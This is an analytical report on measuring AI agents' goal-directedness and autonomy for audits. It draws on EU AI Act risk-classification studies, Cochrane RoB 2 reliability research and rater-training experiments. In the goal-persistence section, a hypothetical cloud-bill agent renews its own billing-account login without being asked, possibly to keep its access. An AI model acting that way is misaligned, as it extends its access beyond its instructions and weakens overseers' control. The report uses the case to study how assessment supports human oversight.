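They start from MacDermott and colleagues' definition, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is trying to achieve that goal. The standard example is a mouse in a maze. Assuming that the mouse is trying to reach the cheese lets an observer predict its path well if it keeps turning towards the cheese, but doesn't help if it wanders at random.

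An observer has to name a system's goal before predicting what it will do, but the same behaviour can fit many goals. A mouse going after cheese may want that particular piece or any cheese, and it may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could tell a goal from the same goal with one condition added. For most of a tennis match, a player who wants to win can look the same as one who wants to win by a wide margin. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness indicates only how well the observer's model fits the system.

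Assessors who score goal persistence would face this problem whenever an agent changes course. Suppose the cloud-bill agent tries to close an unused project, is refused permission, and spends the next week negotiating a discount with the cloud provider. Two assessors could agree on every fact in the log and still score the agent differently. One who describes its goal as "lower the bill" would give it a 3 for finding another route, while one who describes the goal as "close unused projects" would give it a 1 for giving up at the first obstacle.

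Other agents make the problem worse. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the cheese. A mouse that moves away from it may be bluffing, or it may just be bad at following the scent. Similarly, if the cloud-bill agent stops cancelling services while a second agent talks to the provider, it may be waiting for a better moment, or it may have dropped the task.

Looking inside the model would not obviously help. Researchers have trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a model's internal activity, but they have to choose examples of goal-directed systems to train them on. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this still leaves the problem of telling one goal from a slightly more detailed one.

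To get assessors to agree, though, a regulator only needs them to use the same description of the agent's goal, whether or not it matches the agent's real goal. It could require them to take the goal from the company's written instruction, and it could set the same obstacles for every assessment. For example, in each of 20 runs, testers might refuse one permission, restart the agent once and send it one unrelated request, then count the runs in which it returned to cutting the bill. If the rules also counted any action that would lower the bill if it succeeded, assessors would no longer disagree about the week of negotiation.

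The test would still have to distinguish an agent that gives up from one that cannot continue. A mouse in a maze with no cheese may look aimless whatever it wants. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a method by Everitt and colleagues could, in theory, deal with such cases. The method first measures an agent's abilities in a controlled setting, then compares its behaviour with the best it could have done with those abilities. For the cloud-bill agent, testers could check beforehand that it knows how to negotiate a discount, and then count a failure to try against its persistence.

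Rajcic and Søgaard are more doubtful about precise descriptions of goals, which they consider highly impractical and hard to extend beyond simple examples. This seems a strong objection to a general theory of AI systems' goals. It is weaker for an audit, where the company has usually written down what it asked the agent to do and assessors only need a common convention.

A convention can produce agreement without validity, however. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey the metrics and benchmarks that researchers use for different aspects of agenticness, and one of the metrics they list for navigation shows the risk. It scores each attempt to reach a destination like this:

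score = success × (shortest path / path taken)

Success is 1 if the agent arrives and 0 if it does not. Any two people who apply the formula to the same log will get the same score. An agent that arrives by a route twice as long as necessary gets 0.5. An agent that searches for a thousand steps and just misses the destination gets 0, and so does one that stops after its first step. The formula is reasonable for measuring navigation, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that keeps trying and fails from one that gives up. Lassiter and Bent also include the ability to achieve objectives in their definition of goal-directed behaviour, so a benchmark that fits their definition may reward ability more than persistence.

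Fixed tests also cover only the goals that someone thought to write down. Suppose the cloud-bill agent starts renewing its login to the billing account whenever it is about to expire, although nobody asked it to. One assessor might call this a step towards cutting the bill, and another a separate goal of keeping its access. The company's instruction would not resolve the disagreement, because it does not mention the login.

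## Decision trees for risk classes under the EU AI Act

A regulator can settle one question in advance by telling every assessor to take an agent's goal from the company's written instruction. A decision tree is meant to do the same for a whole classification by breaking the overall judgement into smaller questions. The most direct evidence on how such trees affect agreement about AI systems seems to come from the risk classes of the EU AI Act, which determine which duties apply. These classes don't measure agenticness, but assigning them is a similar task because people read a rule and a description of a system, then pick a level.

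### The Act's risk classes

The European Commission explains the Act with a pyramid of four levels.

| Level | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring by governments | The Act prohibits it |
| High risk | Software that selects job applicants | The provider must manage risks, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and declare conformity |
| Limited risk | Chatbots | Users must know that they are dealing with AI |
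| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No mandatory requirements |

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under one of the EU product laws in Annex I. Or its provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists four grounds on which Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or does preparatory work. A system that profiles people can't qualify.

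The risk pyramid simplifies the law. Gil Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that "limited risk" is not really a level, because the transparency duties apply alongside the others. A high-risk chatbot, for example, has both sets of duties. If assessors can give it only one class, one could answer "high" and another "limited" and both may be right, but the agreement coefficient will count them as disagreeing.

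### Eight systems and 20 questions

Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) tested a decision tree of 20 questions in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*. They based the tree on a draft of the Act and developed it with the help of two legal experts. The questions cover protected values and the system's objective, domain, and technology or use. Users answer at most 12 of them. The first question is whether the system could cause "significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values".

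All 16 participants worked in AI-related fields, and seven had a legal background. Each participant classified four systems from the text of the draft, then four different systems with the tree. Hanif and colleagues rotated the systems so that eight people classified each one from the text and the other eight used the tree.

Four of the systems were obvious, meaning the draft dealt with them. The other four came from publications that described them as hard to classify.

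| System | Type | Published class | What participants disputed when using the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Obvious | Minimal | No dispute reported |
| Recognition of patients' emotions | Obvious | High | Whether it significantly harms fundamental rights |
| Remote biometric identification of political protesters | Obvious | Unacceptable | No dispute reported |
| System that converses with people | Obvious | Limited | No dispute reported |
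| Truck-driver fatigue monitor that plays a sound to push the driver to drive longer | Not obvious | Unacceptable | Whether it distorts behaviour or benefits people |
| Social robot for children with autism | Not obvious | High or limited | Whether it causes significant harm, and whether it is unsuitable for a vulnerable group |
| Automatic speech transcription | Not obvious | High or minimal | Whether it interacts with people and so needs transparency |
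| Assessment of the risk of reoffending | Not obvious | High | Whether reoffenders are a vulnerable group |

### What the tree changed

Hanif and colleagues calculated accuracy only for the obvious systems, because only these had a class they could treat as correct. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. The counts of correct answers below follow from their percentages and the rotation of the systems.

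| | From the text | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy, obvious systems** | | |
| All participants | 65.6% (21 of 32) | 71.9% (23 of 32) |
| Lawyers | 71.4% (10 of 14) | 78.6% (11 of 14) |
| Non-lawyers | 61.1% (11 of 18) | 66.7% (12 of 18) |
| **Alpha, obvious systems** | | |
| All participants | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Lawyers | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Non-lawyers | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| **Alpha, other systems** | | |
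| All participants | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Lawyers | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Non-lawyers | 0.16 | −0.03 |

Accuracy rose because each group gave one more correct answer. The lawyers gave fewer answers, so each one counts for more. This is the only reason accuracy rose more among lawyers (7.1 percentage points) than among non-lawyers (5.6), a difference Hanif and colleagues find interesting.

Agreement rose on the obvious systems and fell close to chance on the others. Every alpha in the table is below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Hanif and colleagues take this as a sign that the draft's criteria needed refinement.

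They also suggest that lawyers agreed less with each other when using the tree because they already knew intuitively how to classify a system, and the tree led them to different answers. The timings fit this explanation. All eight participants who knew the draft took longer with the tree, while seven of the eight who didn't know the draft were faster with the tree.

Part of the contrast between lawyers and non-lawyers may come from which systems they classified with each method. The rotation balanced the systems across all 16 participants, but not within each group. When lawyers classified obvious systems from the text, five of their 14 answers were about the spam filter and three about the emotion-recognition system, which divided people. With the tree, two were about the spam filter and four about emotion recognition, so the lawyers had a harder mix. The non-lawyers had an easier mix with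 the tree, as their answers about the spam filter rose from three to six. These differences could have lowered the lawyers' alpha and raised the non-lawyers' even if the tree had no effect on either group.

Participants must also have disagreed more about the supposedly obvious systems than the published explanations show. If they had split evenly on emotion recognition and agreed on the other three obvious systems, alpha with the tree would have been about 0.81 instead of 0.44.

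Every figure in the table has other limits. The study had only sixteen participants and eight systems, and Hanif and colleagues give no confidence intervals for alpha. Everyone used the tree second, so practice may have helped them or tiredness may have hurt them. Participants saw only a one-sentence description of each system, and some said they had to make assumptions about its purpose or data. Several participants with ethics expertise tended to call every system prohibited, regardless of the tree's questions.

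The adopted Act also rewrote much of the draft's Annex III, added the Article 6(3) exemption and created separate rules for general-purpose AI. Hanif and colleagues say their tree would need a new first question and several other changes. Some of the disputes might be easier to settle now that Annex III explicitly lists emotion recognition. Transparency duties also apply to emotion recognition systems, so the participants who answered "high" and those who answered "limited" would each have named duties that can apply.

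### How one answer changes the class

The fatigue monitor shows that a decision tree can fail to reduce disagreement. All participants knew that the system measures how tired a truck driver is and plays a sound to push the driver to drive longer. Some classified it as prohibited because they thought it violates human dignity and distorts behaviour. Others thought it benefits drivers and employers and is suitable for a workplace, so they classified it as high-risk. A prohibited classification would ban the product, while a high-risk one would let the company sell it once it had met the requirements for high-risk systems.

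The tree only moved this judgement into a question about distorting behaviour, which is just as hard to answer as the original question about the class. Participants split even earlier on the emotion-recognition system. Nearly half thought it did no significant harm to fundamental rights and classified it as limited risk. The others thought it might do such harm but would also benefit patients, and classified it as high risk. One participant with a legal background asked what "significant harm" means and when harm becomes significant.

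Someone who classifies from the text can weigh all the considerations at once, and may settle on a middle class when they point in different directions. With a tree, people must commit to an answer at each step, and an early wrong answer can rule out the class they would otherwise have chosen. This may be why agreement fell on the harder systems, although the experiment was too small to establish that the drop was real.

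Occasional disagreements also add up along a path. If two assessors agree on each question 95% of the time, independently of their other answers, they will follow the same path through 12 questions only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). If they agree on each question 99% of the time, they will do so 89% of the time. Agreement on the class would be higher, because different paths can lead to the same class, but a long tree still needs very clear questions.

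The order of the questions also matters. Suppose two assessors answer a vague question differently for 10% of systems when it comes first. If factual questions come before it and settle the class of 80% of systems, the assessors will answer it differently for only 2% of all systems, provided it is no harder for the systems that remain.

A tree for agenticness would therefore work better if it started with questions that assessors can answer from records. For the cloud-bill agent, assessors could use the logs to answer "Did the agent make any change last quarter that no employee approved?" They would probably disagree more if asked "Does the agent act with significant independence?", just as assessors disagreed about "significant harm".

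### A web tool for the final Act

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built a decision tree for the Act's final text that avoids some of these problems. Users of their web tool choose from lists of the Act's exclusions, prohibited practices, product laws and high-risk uses, rather than answering a general question about harm to fundamental rights. The tool can also place a system in both the high-risk and limited-risk classes, or give the result that the Act does not apply.

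The study had 78 participants, all employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. In the first phase, researchers watched 11 of them apply the tool to AI projects from their own work. These included a program that detects fights in video from trains and a chatbot for cybersecurity questions. In the second phase, the other 67 used the tool alone while it recorded how long they spent on each question and which help they opened.

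Lists did not make every question easy. In the first phase, participants had trouble with four terms in particular:

- "AI system", the definition that determines whether the Act applies at all
- "safety component", which the Act defines differently from some of the product laws it refers to
- "direct interaction with natural persons"
- "synthetically generated content".

When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system rather than its intended use, which often led them to the wrong class. Participants also found classification harder when a system was still in development or had many possible uses.

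In the second phase, 21 of the 67 users reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether EU product law requires a third-party assessment. To answer it, a user has to know which of 20 laws might cover the product and what each one requires. Most engineers don't know the answer, but unlike the meaning of the vague term "significant harm", it is definite in many cases, so a better explanation or a call to a specialist could resolve the difficulty.

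Users opened definitions and examples of classified systems more than any other kind of help. Only about 9% opened an expert's contact details, yet the questionnaire item about having an expert available got the highest score. Schnitzer and colleagues attribute this to experts being very useful to the people who need one and irrelevant to everyone else. Links to the wording of the Act were the least effective form of help.

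Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure agreement between raters. Participants classified systems from their own work, and the paper reports neither a comparison of independent classifications of the same system nor an overall accuracy rate. The conclusion that the tool's support features led to "more consistent classification outcomes" therefore goes further than the data. The records and questionnaires show which help people opened and what they thought of it, but two people can read the same example, feel confident and choose different classes.

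### How many systems are unclear

Two studies by related German organisations indicate how often the classes are hard to apply to commercial AI. The first, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), classified 106 systems used in business functions such as marketing, accounting and human resources, under the drafts then being negotiated. It found 19 systems high-risk (18%), 44 low-risk (42%) and one possibly prohibited. The class of the remaining 42 (40%) was unclear.

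Some systems were unclear because a phrase in the draft was ambiguous. A bank that looks for money laundering because the law requires it may or may not be acting "on behalf of" law enforcement. Cameras on a bridge that detect damage to passing trains may or may not be a "safety component", since they are not part of the train or the railway, but an accident could follow if they miss something. Other systems were unclear because their descriptions lacked detail, and appliedAI acknowledges that more information might have reduced the number of unclear cases.

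"Unclear" is not a legal class, so a company with one of these systems would still have to choose a class. If two assessors each tossed a coin for the 42 unclear systems and agreed on all the others, they would disagree on about 21, or 20% of the whole set. appliedAI assumes that companies in doubt will choose high risk to protect themselves, but its discussions with European institutions suggested that most of the unclear systems could belong in the lower-risk class. A company's assessor and a regulator's assessor might therefore disagree on most of the 42, which would be worse than the coin-toss result.

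These are calculations about what could happen, not measurements. appliedAI asked the European institutions whether different people agree and encouraged them to review the unclear cases.

The second study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the final Act to classify 628 German AI start-ups by their highest-risk product. It could not classify 69 of them (11%). Of the other 559, it classified 25.4% as high-risk, 26.3% as subject to transparency duties and 48.3% as low-risk.

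The drop in unclear cases from 40% to 11% does not show that the final text is clearer. The two studies covered different kinds of AI, and when reviewers in the second disagreed, they chose the class they considered most reasonable. The second study also left out the Article 6(3) exemption because there was no guidance on it at the time.

Many of the remaining doubts were about facts. Software that plans work shifts might be low-risk if it uses only predicted customer numbers, but could easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. An assessor may not be able to tell from a start-up's website which data the software uses. Rewording a tree's questions cannot supply that information, but it can make clear what the assessor needs to find out.

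The classification process produced high agreement, but this is little evidence of whether independent raters would agree. Five language models voted on each product, and two experienced reviewers then checked the result. The final class matched the models' class for 501 of the 559 start-ups (89.6%). Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.84, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. But the reviewers started from the models' answer and could accept it, and the figure excludes start-ups that were too unclear to classify. In 49 of the 58 mismatches, the reviewers changed the models' class from high-risk to low-risk.

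The two reviewers checked the models' answers independently before discussing their differences, but appliedAI Institute for Europe does not report how often they initially agreed. It says it did not use stronger methods because the study was exploratory.

### The Commission's worked examples

Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified examples to help practitioners apply the rules to their own systems. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the part on Annex III gives examples for each high-risk purpose of systems that are high-risk, systems that are not, and systems that Article 6(3) exempts. The exempt systems should be especially useful as anchoring examples because they lie close to the high-risk boundary.

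The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include an example on credit scoring. Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. Under the draft, a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk if its provider does not intend it to evaluate anyone's personal finances. An assessor can apply this to a new product by checking what data it uses and whom it scores.

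Another credit example could cause disagreement. The guidelines say that sole traders count as natural persons in relation to their commercial activity. But according to the example that follows, a system that scores the owner of a small business that is not a legal entity does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. An assessor who relies on the rule could call such a system high-risk, while one who relies on the example would not. A calibration session could reveal such conflicts before they affect a real company.

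The draft also answers two questions that divided raters in the tests of autonomy scales. First, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, because the class depends on the system's intended purpose. A provider can't exempt an agent that ranks job applicants just by having a recruiter approve each decision. Assessors therefore don't have to score directness of impact, although the human's role can help show that a system's task is only preparatory or procedural. Second, when several AI systems, including agents, work together towards a high-risk purpose, assessors must treat them as one system.

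Classifying a system by its intended purpose should help assessors agree, since they can all read the provider's statement of it. But Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) warns that a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by describing the system narrowly if people will realistically use it for a high-risk purpose. Assessors could therefore read the same statement and still disagree about how customers will realistically use the system.

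The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for products. The final guidelines will not be binding unless the EU's Court of Justice confirms their interpretation.

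None of the studies above tested whether the guidelines improve agreement, because all were complete before the draft came out. A regulator could repeat Hanif and colleagues' experiment with the final Act, giving a random half of the assessors the official examples. The systems they classify should not appear in the guidelines, since assessors who look up the same example will agree on it whether or not they understand the rule.

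## Calibration sessions and written instructions in medical evidence reviews

Medical researchers have measured how agreement changes when raters hold a calibration session and write down what they decide. The raters were working on systematic reviews, which gather the trials of a treatment and combine their results. Before combining the results, reviewers judge how far flaws in each trial could have distorted its findings. Cochrane, an international network that publishes such reviews, recommends the risk-of-bias tool RoB 2 for this judgement.

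RoB 2 is a useful test case because it combines a rubric with a decision tree, and trained researchers use it. If those researchers still disagree, a regulator shouldn't expect a rubric and a decision tree to be enough to get auditors to agree on how agentic an AI system is.

### From answers to a rating

Reviewers apply RoB 2 to one result at a time, since a trial might count deaths accurately but measure pain badly. According to *The composite quality score*, the tool has 22 "signalling questions" divided among five domains, each a possible source of bias. Reviewers answer each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. Algorithms then help turn the answers into a rating for each domain. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* lists the possible ratings as low risk, some concerns and high risk. For the overall rating, *Effectiveness of wearable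 technology‐based physical activity interventions for adults*, a review of trials in people with diabetes, used the worst of the five domain ratings.

The algorithm proposes the same rating whenever raters give the same answers, but raters can still disagree about the answers. Suppose a paper doesn't explain how staff were kept from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. One rater answers "no information", and the algorithm proposes "some concerns". Another knows how that hospital usually runs trials and answers "probably yes", which can lead to "low risk". As with the tree for the EU AI Act, raters have a smaller question to judge, but it isn't much easier to answer.

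### Four experienced raters and 70 trials

In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four raters with substantial expertise in systematic reviews independently used the tool to rate the main outcome of the same 70 randomly sampled trials. Fleiss' kappa for the overall rating was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24), which is "slight" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. A rating took 28 minutes on average.

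The next table gives kappa by domain. The descriptions are simplified from *Enhancing study quality assessment*, a guide for anaesthesiologists.

| Domain | What raters consider | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | How the trial allocated patients and concealed the allocation | 0.45 |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | Whether patients and staff kept to the planned treatment | 0.04 or 0.21 |
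| Missing outcome data | How much data is missing, why, and how the researchers handled it | 0.22 |
| Measurement of the outcome | Whether the method was objective and reliable | 0.22 to 0.30 |
| Selection of the reported result | Whether the researchers reported selectively | 0.30 |

Deviations has two kappa values because raters answer different questions depending on which effect they assess. Kappa was 0.04 when they assessed the effect of assigning patients to a treatment, whether or not the patients took it, and 0.21 when they assessed the effect of adhering to it.

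Raters agreed most about randomisation, probably because researchers often report how they did it. The overall kappa was lower than the kappa for most domains. Using the worst domain rating as the overall rating could produce this pattern, since two raters who agree on four domains will still differ overall if one finds a more serious problem in the fifth.

Minozzi and colleagues attribute the difficulties mainly to unfamiliar terms, the wording of the questions, changes from the previous tool and raters' poor knowledge of the trials' subject matter. They conclude that raters need intensive training and calibration exercises before they use RoB 2.

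### Written instructions for one review

Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) tested that advice in the follow-up, *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, while working on a Cochrane review of cannabis and cannabinoids for people with multiple sclerosis. Four raters assessed 80 results from 16 trials, covering seven outcomes.

The team began with a calibration exercise on five trials. Kappa for the overall rating was −0.15, slightly worse than chance, and agreement was no better than "fair" in any domain. The team then wrote instructions on how to answer the signalling questions for this treatment and this disease. With the instructions, kappa was 0.11 for the first five trials and 0.42, or "moderate", for the other 11.

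The written instructions for a review of cannabis trials might cover patients who guess their treatment. Cannabis can have noticeable effects, so some patients may realise that they are not taking a placebo. If they also report their own pain, that belief could influence the result. The instructions could specify which outcomes this affects and what evidence of guessing a rater needs before answering "probably yes". A general handbook for trials of every treatment could hardly go into this much detail.

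The instructions probably account for only part of the rise from −0.15 to 0.42. The first five trials appear to be the same five that the team used for calibration, since five and 11 make up all 16 trials in the review. If so, the fairest comparison is the rise from −0.15 to 0.11 on those five trials. The other 11 may have been easier to rate, and by then the raters had more practice. Also, no comparison group practised for as long without written instructions.

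Surprisingly, raters barely agreed about five trials they had already discussed. Those trials may have been unusually hard, or the prevalence effect may have lowered kappa. Even with the instructions, agreement ranged from none to "almost perfect" across domains.

The average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. But *The composite quality score* reports that the calibration exercise and the writing took about 40 hours over three months, and it stresses that agreement was still only moderate afterwards. Scoring five trials at the original pace would take one rater about 14 hours, so if the 40 hours are each rater's own time, most of that time went to discussion and writing.

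On that assumption, the preparation took about six hours more than it saved in this review. At the original pace, a rater would have needed about 45 hours for all 16 trials. Forty hours of preparation plus 16 trials at 41 minutes each comes to about 51 hours. An auditor who expected to assess dozens of similar agents could save time overall, though raters would probably have become faster with practice anyway.

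### What happens in a session

A calibration session for the cloud-bill agent might start with four assessors separately scoring the same five practice deployments. If they talked first, their scores might match and hide where they read the rubric differently.

The assessors then compare their scores and calculate agreement for each property. CAEP's *Inter-rater reliability*, a definition from an American body that accredits teacher-training programmes, treats calculating reliability coefficients as part of calibration. Without these figures, a group may spend an hour on one memorable case and overlook a property on which its members consistently disagree.

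Suppose two assessors gave goal persistence a 3 on one deployment and two gave it a 2. They agree that the agent retried a refused cancellation twice and then emailed an engineer. Two consider the email another route around the obstacle, and the other two think the agent handed the problem over. The group decides on a rule and writes it down: "An email asking for help counts as stopping, unless the agent keeps working on the bill while it waits."

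An assessor who missed the meeting could apply this rule by checking the logs for what the agent did after sending the email. An assessor given the instruction "Use judgement when the agent asks for help" would know that the group had discussed such requests, but not how to score them.

Next, the assessors independently score five new deployments. The old ones would be a poor test because everyone remembers how they settled disagreements about them. If agreement on a property is still low, the group compares scores again and revises the rule.

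*Teaching raters to see*, an overview of rater training in health professions education, also suggests comparing performances at adjacent levels. For agents, a trainer could put a clear 2 beside a clear 3 and ask raters what evidence separates them. This is more useful than comparing a 1 with a 3 if most disputes are between 2 and 3.

Reviewers often do much less than this. In the diabetes review, two people tried RoB 2 on three articles to make sure they understood the criteria. They settled later disagreements by discussion or by consulting a colleague. This produces a single rating for each trial, but if nobody records the reason for it, the same disagreement can recur on the next trial.

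### Training with known scores

Psychologists who study job appraisals have run many more experiments on rater training. They favour frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared standard by showing them examples whose scores the trainer already knows. Unlike a calibration group, which decides for itself how to read the rubric, these trainees learn a standard set by someone else.

*Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* (Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues, 2012) describes a typical 45-minute training session. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality, such as decisiveness, and discusses behaviour at different levels. The trainees watch a practice video of a manager and score it. The trainer writes their scores on a board for the group to discuss, then explains which score the manager should have received and why.

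The first major meta-analysis of such training was Woehr and Huffcutt's *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994). Roch, Woehr and colleagues updated it in *Rater training revisited* (2012), with over four times as many studies. Both found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports effect sizes of d = 0.83 for the first and d = 0.50 for the second.

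Here d is the difference in average accuracy between trained and untrained raters, in standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters when d is 0.83, and about 69% when d is 0.50. The estimate of 0.50 deserves more weight because it comes from many more studies. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note that the two meta-analyses also measured accuracy differently.

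When scores are compared with a legal cut-off, it matters which measure of accuracy improves. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on Borman's differential accuracy, the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores. Like the consistency versions of the intraclass correlation, it does not change if an assessor always scores one point too high. Hoffman and colleagues also found that training made the overall level of scores more accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average error in a rater's overall level was 0.56 points after training, compared with 0.71 in the control group.

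Rater error training warns people about habits such as leniency, or letting a good first impression raise every score. It reduces these habits, but Rosales Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that it can also make ratings less accurate, possibly because raters who learn to distrust uniformly high scores mark down people who are good at everything. Auditors repeatedly warned against overrating agents might similarly underrate a system that deserves a 3 on every property.

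### Accuracy without agreement, and the reverse

These effect sizes describe accuracy, meaning how close ratings are to scores set by experts. They do not show how much more often two trained raters would agree, because Woehr and Huffcutt measured two kinds of accuracy and two kinds of rating error, but not agreement between raters.

High accuracy guarantees some agreement. If every assessor's total is within half a point of the correct one, no two assessors can be more than a point apart. But assessors can also agree on a total that is wrong.

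*Rater training* tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately. The training content made raters agree more with each other, but they were no more accurate than a carefully designed control group. Practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. A regulator that only explained its rubric to auditors might therefore get scores that are more consistent but no more accurate. Auditors probably also need to score practice systems and get feedback on their mistakes.

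Measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct scores. In Hoffman and colleagues' experiment, three graduate students rated the videos independently and then agreed on a set of scores. Each had received 30 hours of assessor training over six days, plus a day of review every year. "Accuracy" in such a study therefore means agreement with a small, well-trained panel. For some properties of agents, a regulator could use a standard that doesn't depend on a panel's opinion. For example, it could run a practice system and base the directness score on the number of changes that nobody approved.

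### Examples and descriptions without training

Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether examples could replace training. They randomly assigned 151 students to three groups and had them all rate the same two videos of managers. One group had examples of effective and ineffective behaviour printed on the rating form, another received frame-of-reference training, and a control group had neither.

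The examples improved accuracy about as much as the training did. Compared with the control group, partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation in accuracy is associated with group membership, was 0.18 for the examples and 0.19 for the training. Training did better on the overall level of scores, with an average error of 0.56 points, compared with 0.63 for the examples.

This is encouraging for anchoring examples, which cost far less than training every auditor. But the experiment measured accuracy, not agreement, and a trainer read the examples aloud, so these students had a little more help than an auditor given only a document. The examples also illustrated good and bad performance in general, without exact scores. Hoffman and colleagues chose this design partly because raters can mistake an example attached to a score for a requirement. For instance, an auditor might refuse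 to give an agent a 3 for persistence because it didn't resume after a restart, even though the example mentioned this as only one sign of persistence.

Short descriptions of each level seem less reliable. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, Clark and Rooney (2021) asked experienced handlers and trainers to score explosives search dogs from 1 to 5 on 11 traits. One group rated dogs that search vehicles, and another rated dogs that search for buried bombs. For each trait, the raters scored five video clips using only the numbers, then five more with a phrase describing each level.

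Agreement, measured as an intraclass correlation, rose in 13 of the 22 comparisons and fell in nine. In the vehicle group, it rose from 0.56 to 0.83 for independence and fell from 0.84 to 0.63 for distraction. Independence meant searching without constant guidance, so it resembles underspecification. Clark and Rooney suggest that descriptions help most with abstract traits and less with traits like obedience to commands, which raters already understand clearly.

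That is plausible, but five clips per condition is very few. Traits with unusually low agreement on the first five clips would tend to improve on the next five by chance, and traits with high agreement to get worse. Raters also always received the descriptions second. Many of the phrases used words like "often" and "usually", which Clark and Rooney acknowledge are open to interpretation. They recommend describing precise behaviour instead.

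### How long training lasts

There is little evidence on how long these gains last. Hoffman and colleagues tested their students immediately after the session, so their result doesn't show whether training still helps an auditor months later. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues retested people after a month, in one study of 85 students and another of 42 employees. The accuracy of their observations, measured with a checklist about a short film, improved after training and again at the follow-up. But it improved regardless of the type of training, which suggests that people were getting better at the test.

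A month is also short compared with an annual audit cycle. The yearly review day for Hoffman and colleagues' experts is a sensible precaution, but it does not show that a year is the right interval. A regulator could find the right interval by mixing a few systems with known scores into auditors' ordinary work and retraining the auditors when their errors begin to grow.

### Teams that agree only with themselves

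Local instructions may make assessors within a team agree while separate teams diverge. Suppose two audit firms each hold a calibration session on the cloud-bill agent, whose approval step customers can turn off. One firm scores the default setting and gives directness a 2, while the other scores the most the agent can do and gives directness a 3. Every assessor follows their firm's rule, so a regulator who checked the firms separately would find perfect agreement in both, even though the company's score would depend on which firm it hired.

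Cochrane reviews provide some evidence that teams can differ this much. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, two outside reviewers independently rated 109 physical therapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews without seeing the published ratings. They then agreed on a joint rating for each trial, which the researchers compared with Cochrane's. Weighted kappa for the overall rating was 0.02, meaning agreement was almost exactly at chance level. Across domains, the median was 0.19 and the highest was 0.62, for how the trial generated its random sequence.

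Each team had the chance to settle its own differences before finalising its ratings, so team consensus did little to make a rating reproducible by outsiders. However, the study used the original risk-of-bias tool, not RoB 2, and compared ratings at one point in time. It did not test whether local instructions had caused the gap, or whether the gap was growing.

A shared handbook doesn't necessarily make teams judge consistently either. *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews* found that judgements in Cochrane reviews often didn't follow Cochrane's own handbook, even on a question on which raters usually agree fairly well. Some of those judgements may have been correct, because reviewers could have had information they didn't report. Moore, Higgins and Dwan (2023), in *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials*, found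 similar problems with RoB 2 during 19 months as Cochrane editors. Despite detailed guidance, webinars and answers to common questions, users often applied it in ways its developers had not intended, such as rating a whole study instead of one result.

The best reply to the objection is that raters also disagree without local instructions. The four experts in the first Minozzi study had no review-specific rules and reached a kappa of only 0.16. *Evaluation of the Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing the risk of bias* cites a study of the original tool in which reliability was better with review-specific guidance, ranging from "fair" to "almost perfect" by domain. The medical-education *Guidelines* on observing clinical skills report that supervisors who watch the same encounter apply different criteria whatever form they use, and that training reduces these differences but does not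 eliminate them. Local rules may therefore replace each rater's own interpretation of a rubric with one shared by the team. Because the rules are written down, other teams can also see that interpretation and object to it.

This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that separate teams would agree. In the second Minozzi study, the same four raters went through calibration and then used the instructions. A stronger test would have been to give the instructions to four new people and compare their ratings with the original team's.

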